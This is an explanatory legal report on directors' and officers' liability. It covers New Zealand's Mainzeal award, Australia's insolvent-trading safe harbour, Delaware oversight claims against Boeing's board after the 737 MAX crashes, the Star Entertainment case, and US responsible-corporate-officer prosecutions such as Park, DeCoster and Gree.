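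The directors did owe money under section 136. Since that section concerns particular obligations, the Supreme Court of New Zealand measured the loss by the new debts that Mainzeal took on in breach of it and never paid. These included debts from four major projects that Mainzeal agreed to after January 2011, when the directors could still reasonably expect the company to pay its short-term bills, but not obligations due much later. From 5 July 2012 they had no reasonable grounds to expect it to pay any new debts. That day Paul Collins, who had recently joined the board, warned Yan by email that the bank would be repaid but the unsecured creditors were "seriously exposed".

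| Calculation under section 136 | NZ$ million |
|---|---|
| Unpaid obligations on the four major projects | 31.5 |
| Other subcontractors | 34.2 |
| Trade creditors | 9.5 |
| Less advances from related companies | −11.7 |
| Less retentions (pay withheld from subcontractors as security) | −18.1 |
| Less expected payments to creditors from the liquidation | −5.6 |
| **Compensation** | **39.8** |

The liquidators dropped the retentions from their claim because it was unclear how many dated from after the breaches. The court was satisfied that the true loss was higher than the final figure.

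The choice of measure matters a lot when a company replaces old debts with equal new ones, as the bakery chain that broke even did. The chain's directors would normally owe nothing under section 214 or section 135, but under section 136 they could owe the full amount of the new debts. The new suppliers would have to share this money with the other creditors. The Mainzeal award went to all the creditors, including those whose debts had not counted towards it, and the court acknowledged that this was incoherent.

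Yan was liable for the whole $39.8 million. The court capped the liability of Shipley, Tilby and Gomm at $6.6 million each, about a sixth of the total, and added interest from the date of liquidation. Yan was far more to blame, because he had given the assurances, had a potential conflict of interest as the shareholder's representative, and had set off the final collapse. The court accepted that all four directors were honest and that the other three had gained nothing personally from the breaches, but it did not treat either fact as a reason to reduce the total award.

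### Criticism of section 135

Liu argues that phrases such as "substantial risk" and "serious loss" give directors little practical guidance, and may push them into closing companies that could have survived. Geof Shirtcliffe (2024) of the Law Commission, the state agency that advises New Zealand's government on law reform, called both duties "particularly unclear and difficult to apply". The Supreme Court of New Zealand tried to help by setting out what directors should do when they see trouble. Directors may take a reasonable time to review the company's position and get independent advice, and can then continue under a plan that deals with the risks. Judges must guard against hindsight. But trading for years while insolvent on the balance sheet is generally unacceptable unless the company has support the directors can reasonably rely on.

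Directors can breach section 135 even when carrying on is better for the creditors as a whole, a more serious objection that this guidance does not address. If the builder's contract had a 75% chance of success, the creditors would receive $8.5 million on average, more than the $8 million from closing. But they would still have a 25% chance of recovering only $4 million of the $10 million they were owed, which a court could well call a substantial risk of serious loss. The directors could not defend themselves by arguing that closing would also have cost the creditors money. The court rejected that kind of argument because the section also protects people who deal with the company later, who should not have to bear a serious risk for the benefit of existing creditors.

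Liu suggests repealing section 135, adding a safe harbour, or limiting liability to cases where creditors as a whole were likely to do worse than in an immediate liquidation. The last option would allow the contract with the 75% chance and forbid the one with the 20% chance. But repealing section 135 would not have reduced the award against the Mainzeal directors, because all of it came under section 136. A reform meant to encourage rescues would have to deal with section 136 too.

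Both sections remain in force. The Law Commission began its review in August 2025, planned to consult the public in 2026 and aims to finish in 2027. The review was still under way in September 2026, according to *Corporate homicide law raises proportionality concerns* (2026), a statement from the business lobby group BusinessNZ.

### Insolvent trading in Australia

Section 588G of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 requires directors to prevent the company from taking on a debt when it is insolvent, or when the debt would make it insolvent, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect this. Legal 500's *Safe Harbour From Insolvent Trading* (2026), a guide for directors, explains that directors can face civil liability without actual knowledge, because the court also considers what a reasonable person in a similar position would have understood. Mondaq's *ASIC Insolvent Trading and Safe Harbour*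 lists compensation, civil penalties, disqualification and, in serious cases, prosecution among the consequences.

An Australian company is insolvent if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, whatever its balance sheet shows. Mainzeal paid its creditors fairly promptly for most of its life. Its overdue bills became a serious problem only in mid-2012, when they made up almost half of what it owed suppliers. An Australian court might therefore have found that it became insolvent considerably later than January 2011.

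Section 588H gives directors four main defences, which they have to prove. The first is that the director had reasonable grounds to expect, not merely hope, that the company was solvent. The second is that the director reasonably relied on a competent person whose job was to monitor solvency. The third is that the director took no part in management because of illness or some other good reason. The fourth is that the director took all reasonable steps to prevent the company from taking on the debt. Trying to appoint an administrator counts in the director's favour.

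That last defence concerns preventing the debt, rather than reducing creditors' losses as the British every-step defence does. It therefore suits a director who wants to stop trading better than one who wants to attempt a rescue. According to Mondaq's *Director Duties In A Restructuring*, a court in New South Wales accepted in 2026 that fear of insolvent-trading liability was a legitimate consideration for the directors of the LJ Hooker estate-agency group, who had called in administrators in June 2020.

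### Entering the safe harbour and staying in it

The safe harbour in section 588GA is meant for directors who want to attempt a rescue. To qualify, a director who suspects that the company is or may become insolvent must start developing a plan that is reasonably likely to leave the company better off than immediate administration or liquidation would. Directors do not need to register or ask a court's permission.

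To stay in it, the director must meet several further conditions:

- The director must begin to carry out the plan within a reasonable time, and must keep checking that it still offers a better outcome.
- The company must substantially keep up with its tax reporting and with the pay and pension contributions it owes its employees.
- New debts must be connected with the plan, though they can include ordinary trading debts.
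- If the company later goes into administration or liquidation, the director must hand over the records that the law requires, or may be unable to use them as evidence.

A court judging the plan may consider whether the director stayed informed about the company's finances, kept proper records, acted to prevent misconduct by staff, took advice from a suitably qualified adviser and was working on a restructuring. The director has to produce some evidence that the safe harbour applies, and the claimant must then disprove it. Protection ends when the director abandons the plan, when the plan no longer offers a better outcome, or when an administrator or liquidator takes over. According to Legal 500, the safe harbour does not cover earlier debts, personal guarantees or a director's other duties.

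The Mainzeal directors would have struggled to qualify for Australia's safe harbour on the facts of early 2011. They had a scheme to recover the group's debts to Mainzeal in the form of Chinese building materials, but they had no firm plan to raise the capital the company needed and had taken no legal advice on its solvency.

Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Safe Harbour Advice* (2026) describes how the directors of Mosaic Brands, an Australian fashion retailer, consulted lawyers about the safe harbour from time to time between March 2020 and October 2024, when the group went into administration. Liquidators later began to investigate possible claims against the directors and wanted to see the advice. The Federal Court held that the advice had been confidential to the directors personally, but that they had given up much of that protection by recording the advice in board minutes and giving it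 to the administrators. Directors need records to prove that they took advice seriously, which the BHS board could not do, but the same records may help a liquidator to sue them. The court did not decide whether the safe harbour protects the Mosaic directors.

An independent panel reviewed the safe harbour for the Australian government in 2021. It reported general support for the law, but small businesses had little awareness of it and found it harder to use. The panel recommended clearer guidance and a broader review of insolvency law. It had little data on how often the safe harbour had saved companies, since directors can use it without telling anyone.

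## Keeping an aircraft in service: Boeing's directors and the American duty of oversight

In the United States, if directors ignore a danger to their customers' lives and a disaster follows, shareholders may sue them over the company's losses. The claim rests on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks and not to ignore its warnings. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders then sued Boeing's directors for neglecting this duty.

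### From *Caremark* to an ice-cream maker

The duty of oversight is also called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury. The judge, William Allen, called a claim that directors had breached it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his doctrine and limited it to directors who knew they were not meeting their obligations. Morgan Zurn, a judge of the same court as Allen, applied both rulings to Boeing in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

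Directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways: by making no attempt to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or by having such a system and consciously failing to monitor it, usually by ignoring a warning, which American lawyers call a red flag. In both cases the claimant must prove bad faith.

Suppose a ferry sinks because its hull was cracked. If the ferry company's board had never asked for any information about the condition of its ships, the directors could be liable for having no system to monitor it. If a surveyor had reported the crack to the board and the directors had noted the report but done nothing, they could be liable for ignoring a warning. But if they had ordered a repair that turned out to be useless, they would probably not be liable, even if a competent board would have chosen a better shipyard.

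The bad-faith requirement matches the limit on exculpation clauses, which can cover carelessness but not bad faith. A board that tries to oversee safety but does it badly has not breached the duty of oversight, and the clause protects its directors from a claim of carelessness.

The claim became somewhat easier to bring after the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a listeria outbreak in early 2015 killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products, stop production and lay off over a third of its workers. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying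 reports and passed on only favourable ones. The court let the case proceed, holding that a board must be especially rigorous about a "mission critical" risk, as food safety is for an ice-cream maker, and that complying with some of the regulator's rules did not replace the board's own oversight.

### Suing in the company's name

The shareholders in these cases sue on the company's behalf for its loss, in what is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company, and the shareholders benefit only if their shares gain value. Relatives of the dead can sue Boeing for their own losses, but they receive none of the money its directors pay. Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous to treat Boeing as another victim of the crashes.

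Since the board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, shareholders must first ask it to sue or show that asking would be futile. Asking counts as futile if a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders need specific facts to show this before the other side has to disclose its evidence. Delaware law helps by letting them inspect some company records. Boeing handed over more than 44,000 documents, and Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if something that would have helped the directors did not appear in them, it did not exist.

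At this early stage, a judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. Nobody has given evidence, and the directors may have a good answer. Boeing's directors complained in the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that Zurn had ruled on a "partial record". The events below are the shareholders' version, although much of it comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

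### Boeing before the first crash

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing planned to put larger engines on an existing design, and three people at the meeting said that no director asked how this would affect safety. The new engines tended to tilt the aircraft's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down, and let the software act on the reading of a single sensor that birds, lightning or ice could easily disrupt. In its own analyses, Boeing found that a failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would take four. The manuals for American airlines did not describe the software.

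The directors knew none of this. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Middle managers ran the internal body that reviewed safety complaints, and it had no reporting line to the board. A director who retired in 2011 had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. In the summer of 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote to his managers that, for the first time in his life, he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, but his message did not reach the board.

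### From the first crash to the second

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The MCAS software had repeatedly forced its nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated that without a change to the software the existing fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing reached a similar conclusion in its own assessment.

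On 5 November Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the other directors about the crash. In a half-page email, he mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator, left out MCAS and assured them that the fleet was safe. On 12 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from airlines and pilots. Muilenburg told the board that the claim was "categorically false".

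The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, in an optional telephone call. Nobody took minutes. Muilenburg's notes for the call explained MCAS and described a planned software change as a "further safety enhancement". At the regular meeting in December, the board allowed five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and another five for a list of eight items, including 737 MAX delivery delays. In late February 2019 the directors considered whether to investigate the crash themselves, and resolved to wait until the regulators had finished or the board thought an investigation appropriate.

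The board never decided to keep the aircraft flying, so the business judgment rule was little help to the directors. The board's minutes and agendas from November to March contain no discussion of grounding it, and the airlines kept flying it with the FAA's permission. The board did make a decision in February, but only to delay investigating what had gone wrong, and Zurn counted that resolution as part of the failure to respond.

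On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control although they followed Boeing's emergency procedures. As other countries grounded the aircraft, Muilenburg assured the board that those countries were responding to public and political pressure, not to new facts. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, and only then did the directors discuss whether Boeing should have done so. In April the board set up a committee to examine aircraft safety and spent more than two hours of a meeting on the 737 MAX.

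### What the judge inferred

In September 2021 Zurn allowed the shareholders to pursue claims that the directors had no reporting system and had ignored a warning. The lack of a reporting system closely resembled the failure at Blue Bell. The directors replied that they had monitored the FAA's certification of the aircraft throughout, but Zurn answered that they had done so to keep track of delivery dates and revenue. The warning was an air crash, which a board can learn of without a reporting system. The directors had seen press reports that blamed MCAS, and had accepted Muilenburg's denials without pressing him.

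It was harder to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Zurn relied partly on an email that a director, Arthur Collins, sent five days after the second crash. Collins proposed giving a whole board meeting to quality, and recalled that board meetings at the medical-device company Medtronic, where he and Boeing's lead director David Calhoun had both been directors, always began with product safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. According to the shareholders, neither statement was true, and Zurn took the statements as evidence that Calhoun knew what the board should have done.

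This evidence is enough for an early ruling but might not have been enough at trial. Both the email and the interviews came after the second crash, when the need for oversight was obvious. The Medtronic experience is better evidence because it was earlier, but a director can know of a good practice elsewhere without realising that its absence is a breach of duty. Zurn also wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response to the first crash fell short. "Should have been aware" describes constructive knowledge, which is not enough under *Stone v Ritter*.

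The shareholders also lost their claim over Muilenburg's departure. The board had let him retire in December 2019 with share awards worth about $38.6 million, when it might have dismissed him for misconduct and withheld the awards. Zurn held that the directors could reasonably have wanted to avoid a damaging public dispute.

Zurn also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, because the shareholders had not explained why the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue them. The shareholders had explained this only for claims against the directors themselves. Muilenburg therefore remained a defendant as a director, but the chief engineer and the former head of the airliner division left the case. The dismissal did not depend on what the officers knew, and she did not need to consider whether officers owed the duty at all.

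### $237.5 million from the insurers

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and the court approved the deal in February 2022. The insurers paid Boeing "on behalf of Defendants", according to the agreement quoted in ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*, which also notes that the directors were fully insured. Carrier Management (2021) reports that the directors admitted no wrongdoing and that up to $29.7 million of the money was for the shareholders' lawyers. That left Boeing with at least $207.8 million.

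Insurance mattered because Boeing could not have indemnified the directors for money they owed to Boeing itself. In 2020 Boeing estimated that the crisis had cost it $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation-related costs, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the loss. Boeing also agreed to keep the chief executive and chairman roles separate, and to set up a programme through which employees doing certification work for the FAA could raise concerns. According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, at least three directors must also have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The victims' families received nothing from the settlement, but Boeing set up a $500 million fund for them under a separate agreement with American prosecutors.

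### Officers owe the duty too

Travis Laster, another judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, settled the question about officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, who ran the company's human resources department, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors, though generally only within their own areas. An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it upwards, and one who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as another department's problem. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) describes the ruling as clarifying earlier cases rather than breaking with them.

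Five weeks later, Laster dismissed the whole case. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains that the directors knew of the problem by the end of 2018 and responded to it. During 2019 the company hired consultants, rewrote its policies and introduced new training, and the board fired Fairhurst. There was evidence that harassment continued, but Laster held that directors need only make a good-faith effort and "cannot guarantee success". Because the directors were unlikely to be liable themselves, they could decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so the claim against him also failed. An officer can therefore escape a derivative suit because the board acted properly, regardless of what the officer did.

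Since exculpation clauses do not cover officers in derivative suits, a company can in principle recover its losses from a chief engineer who makes a grossly careless decision, while a director who approved it just as carelessly would owe nothing. But gross carelessness is a demanding test in Delaware, where it means something close to recklessness. Laster also narrowed the difference between officers and directors by requiring bad faith for oversight claims against officers. The lack of exculpation therefore matters much more when an officer makes a bad decision than when he or she overlooks a danger.

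### Rulings and settlements of 2025 and 2026

The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss several oversight claims in the two years after *Marchand*. Since 2023 it has dismissed a number of such claims and let others proceed where shareholders had specific facts about ignored warnings, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

In September 2025 the court allowed claims against two former directors and two former officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, over its compliance with drug regulations. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025), in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*, point out that an administrator appointed in the bankruptcy sued directly, so he did not have to get past a board that might refuse to sue, the obstacle that had protected the officers of Boeing and McDonald's. Sidley (2026) reports that the court allowed the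 claim that the directors had set up no adequate oversight system, but dismissed the claim that they had ignored warnings. It allowed the claim that the officers had ignored warnings because of what they had written in internal messages.

A board's response must also be genuine. Shareholders of eXp World Holdings, an estate-agency group, alleged that its leaders had failed to act on reports of sexual assault. The court let claims against directors and officers proceed because their efforts might have been "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging", while others concealed the problem (quoted in Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*).

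Boeing's directors won the second case. On 5 January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX above Portland, Oregon, causing eight minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, citing what Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) describes as dozens of alleged red flags. Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. By 2024 the board had responded to the crashes with a safety committee and other reforms (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). A law firm's post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, interprets the ruling as stricter on shareholders than other recent cases. The ruling is at least consistent with the McDonald's ruling, since the directors in both cases had tried to deal with the problem and had not fully succeeded.

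Oversight claims almost never reach trial. The first to do so concerned Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to Insurance Journal (2025), shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to stop repeated violations of users' privacy, including those involving the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They also alleged that the board had agreed to have Meta overpay in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, so that Zuckerberg would not be personally liable.

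The shareholders sought at least $7 billion. The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and ended in a settlement after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to give evidence. The amount, made public that November, was $190 million, less than 3% of the claim. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in April 2026. The money goes to Meta and comes from the directors' insurance rather than their own money, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

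Blue Bell's directors went through a full trial that ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for them as very likely, although several days of their testimony had raised doubts about how the company monitored red flags.

### Star Entertainment: a regulator sues for carelessness

Under Australian law, directors and officers can be liable without having acted in bad faith. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires them to show the care and diligence that a reasonable person would show in the same position and circumstances. The companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue them without the board's approval. In December 2022 it sued 11 current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino group, in a case now known as *ASIC v Bekier*.

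Star did a lot of business with Suncity, a "junket" that brought in high-spending gamblers from Asia. Suncity's turnover at Star rose from A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. ASIC alleged that executives kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of criminal links. Star's customers also used China UnionPay bank cards to obtain more than A$900 million at cash machines on its premises. The card company prohibited using the money to gamble, and Star concealed from its bank that customers were doing so.

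In March 2026 the Federal Court found that two executives had breached their duties, according to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had failed to deal properly with a report by the accountants KPMG on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls, and had mishandled the risks of Suncity's private gaming room and the misuse of the cards. ASIC failed to prove two other allegations against him, one about extra credit for junkets. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had failed to inform the board properly about Suncity and had been involved in misleading the bank. Two more executives had admitted breaches before the trial. ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* lists the penalties.

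| Defendant | Post at Star | Penalty | Ban on managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier | Chief executive and managing director | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin | Chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins | Chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore | Chief financial officer | A$60,000 | 9 months |
| Seven non-executive directors | Board members with no management job | None | None |

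Bekier and Martin appealed in July 2026. ASIC did not appeal against its defeat by the seven non-executive directors.

Those directors won even though ASIC had to prove only carelessness. HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* explains that the court judged them on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and executives had kept some of the worst news from the board. Seah and Marazita, in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*, add that non-executives may rely on managers but must question what they receive. Muilenburg also kept bad news from Boeing's board, but the court did not dismiss the case against its directors, because the shareholders' main complaint was that the board had never required managers to report on safety.

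## American product-safety crimes: the Park rule and the Gree dehumidifier convictions

Shareholders who sue directors are trying to recover the company's losses, but two federal product-safety laws let American prosecutors punish an officer even if the company lost nothing. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an officer can be convicted without knowing that anything was wrong, and the maximum prison term is one year. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires prosecutors to prove that the officer knew, but allows up to five years in prison.

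### Dotterweich: the manager of a drug company

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 prohibits companies from shipping adulterated or misbranded food and drugs, and anyone from causing them to do so. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, the less serious class of crime. The maximum penalty rises if the offender meant to defraud or mislead.

Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought only the company, as the drug dealer, could commit the crime. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four.

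In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court summarised the reasoning for holding company officers personally liable. Consumers can do little to protect themselves against bad food and drugs, and a company can act only through people, so Congress chose to put the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if otherwise innocent. Lawyers call such a person a responsible corporate officer. In 1943 the court had declined to define which employees stand in that relation, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

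### Park: rodents in a food warehouse

Acme Markets was a national supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Acme's chief executive, John Park, about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found mouse droppings near the food and a hole that a rodent had chewed in a bale of lime Jello.

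The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the vice president in charge of Baltimore was investigating and would correct the problem. Park later testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

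Prosecutors brought five charges against both Acme and Park, four based on the first inspection and one on the second. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that sanitation was one of many jobs he gave to "dependable subordinates". Under cross-examination he conceded that mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, and that the Baltimore problem showed the system "wasn't working perfectly".

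The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Park even if he had not consciously done wrong or taken part personally, but that his title alone did not make him guilty. They had to decide whether his position gave him authority and responsibility in the situation that led to the charges. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction, six to three. It held that prosecutors make out their case by showing that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Officers have to look for violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them.

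Justice Potter Stewart dissented. He agreed with the majority's standard, which he understood as negligence, but objected that the trial judge had never given it to the jury. In Stewart's view, because the judge had not explained what "responsibility" meant, he had in effect told the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that Park was guilty. The majority conceded that a more precise instruction would have been better.

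The prosecutors did not have to prove that Park had received any warning. They used the 1970 letter, which showed that the same system had already failed in Philadelphia, to answer his claim that he was entitled to rely on his staff. Four of the five charges concerned conditions that existed before the FDA warned him about Baltimore. Unlike liability for wrongful trading in Britain, which depends on a knowledge date, an officer's duty to prevent violations under the *Park* rule begins on the first day in the job.

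### "Powerless" and "every step"

An officer charged under the *Park* rule can argue in defence that he or she was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If the officer produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he or she did have the power. The American officer therefore has a lighter burden than a British director, who has to prove the every-step defence.

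The American wording is stricter about what the officer must have done. Suppose a dairy hires a haulage firm, and one of the firm's drivers switches off the refrigeration to save fuel and falsifies the temperature log. The dairy's chief executive had checked the firm's record and arranged spot inspections, but had not fitted each lorry with a thermometer that reports to head office. If no careful dairy would have thought of doing that, the chief executive took every step that he or she ought to have taken, but was not literally powerless, because he or she could have installed the thermometers.

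The Supreme Court softened this a little. It wrote that the Act does not require the "objectively impossible", and quoted its own earlier statement that the accused can usually prevent a violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. On that view, the dairy's chief executive should be acquitted. But the court also called for "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", and never said outright that prosecutors must prove negligence.

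Park had not asked the trial judge to instruct the jury on the defence of powerlessness, so the court did not decide whether he could have used it. The court doubted that he could, because a chief executive might be able to keep rodents out of 16 warehouses even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

### DeCoster: prison for an outbreak of salmonella

Park's fines came to $250, so the Supreme Court did not have to consider whether an officer could go to prison under the same rule. An appeals court faced that question four decades later in the case of Jack DeCoster, who owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer.

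Murphy (2016) reports in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* that some tests of the company's hens and buildings found salmonella in 2006, and that positive results became more frequent until the autumn of 2010. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella at their egg farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, and in 2009 they hired the same consultants for Iowa. They claimed to have followed all the recommendations there too, but the salmonella persisted. The company tested its eggs once, in April 2009, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and the result was negative. It did not test eggs again or keep any off the market until July 2010.

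The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs. FDA inspectors who visited the company that August found live and dead rodents, holes in the walls, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The company's eggs tested positive at about 39 times the national rate.

Quality Egg pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector, selling eggs with false labels and selling contaminated eggs. The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who had known. The trial judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

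They appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison for an offence that requires no guilty mind. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. Diana Murphy reasoned in the main opinion that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak rather than for what their employees had done. Congress may pass public health laws that do not require proof of a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small and the conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation. She thought that three months for a misdemeanour met both conditions. She also cited a 1943 case in which another appeal court upheld the same sentence for a company president who shipped adulterated eggs.

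Raymond Gruender, who supplied the second vote, agreed with the dissent that imprisoning officers solely for the acts of their subordinates would raise serious constitutional concerns. But he read *Park* as requiring negligence for every such conviction of an officer, and he joined the result because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent.

C. Arlen Beam dissented. He argued that courts must require proof of a guilty mind for any crime that carries prison unless Congress clearly excludes that requirement, and he relied on a Supreme Court decision in favour of a man who had not known that his rifle could fire automatically. Neither Park nor Dotterweich had gone to prison. Dotterweich was fined $500 on each of three counts and given 60 days of probation. Beam also pointed out that the new salmonella-prevention regulations had not applied to the company until July 2010, and that it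 recalled hundreds of millions of eggs once the FDA raised the alarm. He doubted that the DeCosters had even been negligent.

The majority has the stronger argument about negligence, because the DeCosters had solved the same problem in Maine and had years of positive tests from Iowa. They knew about the hazard in the barns but did not know that it had reached the eggs. The case is therefore a poor test of whether an officer who had no warning at all could go to prison. If Gruender is right, it is also a problem that the trial judge found negligence at sentencing, on the balance of probabilities, and that no jury had to be sure of it. The DeCosters had agreed to that procedure when they pleaded guilty.

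Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied* reports that in September 2016 the Eighth Circuit refused to reconsider the case, although three of its judges wanted to. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) declined to hear it the following May. Katten also notes that the FDA's procedures manual no longer required an executive to have known of a violation and taken part in it before the agency would pursue a prosecution.

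### The duty to report a dangerous product

The Consumer Product Safety Act punishes a different failure, keeping a danger secret from the regulator. Under section 15(b), companies that make, import, distribute or sell a consumer product must "immediately" inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion either that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They need not report if they know the CPSC already has adequate information.

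The CPSC depends on these reports. It is a small agency responsible for more than 15,000 kinds of product, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). The memorandum also states that the duty applies to individual directors, officers and agents as well as companies, and that Congress raised the offence from a misdemeanour to a five-year felony in 2008.

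A company can breach section 15(b) without any individual committing a crime, because it must report once its information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a reportable problem, even if nobody at the company drew that conclusion. To convict an individual, prosecutors must show that he or she "knowingly and willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" the violation, as the statute is quoted in *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). For decades the CPSC had enforced the duty only through civil penalties on companies. Charley Loh and Simon Chu were the first executives to face trial.

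### Gree: from the first fires to the recall

Loh was the chief executive of Gree USA and Chu was its chief administrative officer. Gree USA sold dehumidifiers made by Gree Zhuhai, a large Chinese manufacturer whose Hong Kong subsidiary owned most of Gree USA. Loh and Chu owned part of Gree USA and part of a second company, MJC America, that sold the same machines. Much of the chronology comes from Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), which the Gree companies agreed to as part of a deal with prosecutors. Loh and Chu were not parties to that deal, but the statement quotes or describes many of Loh's emails.

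On 26 July 2012 Loh saw a video of a burning dehumidifier. He forwarded it to a manager in Hong Kong in an email marked "urgent", saying it was the third report of a Gree appliance catching fire since about June. He warned of lawsuits and a recall that could cost millions of dollars. On 4 September he reported that Gree USA had tested the machines in its own warehouse and that all of them could catch fire. He said he planned to tell the CPSC.

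The next day the Hong Kong manager promised that the Chinese parent would cover Gree USA's costs. Loh offered to handle the report to the CPSC if the parent would agree to pay all future costs. On 10 September he wrote to the head of Gree Zhuhai that headquarters had told him not to report, and that anyone who withheld such information could face prosecution. He threatened to go to the CPSC within days unless he received clear instructions, but nobody answered.

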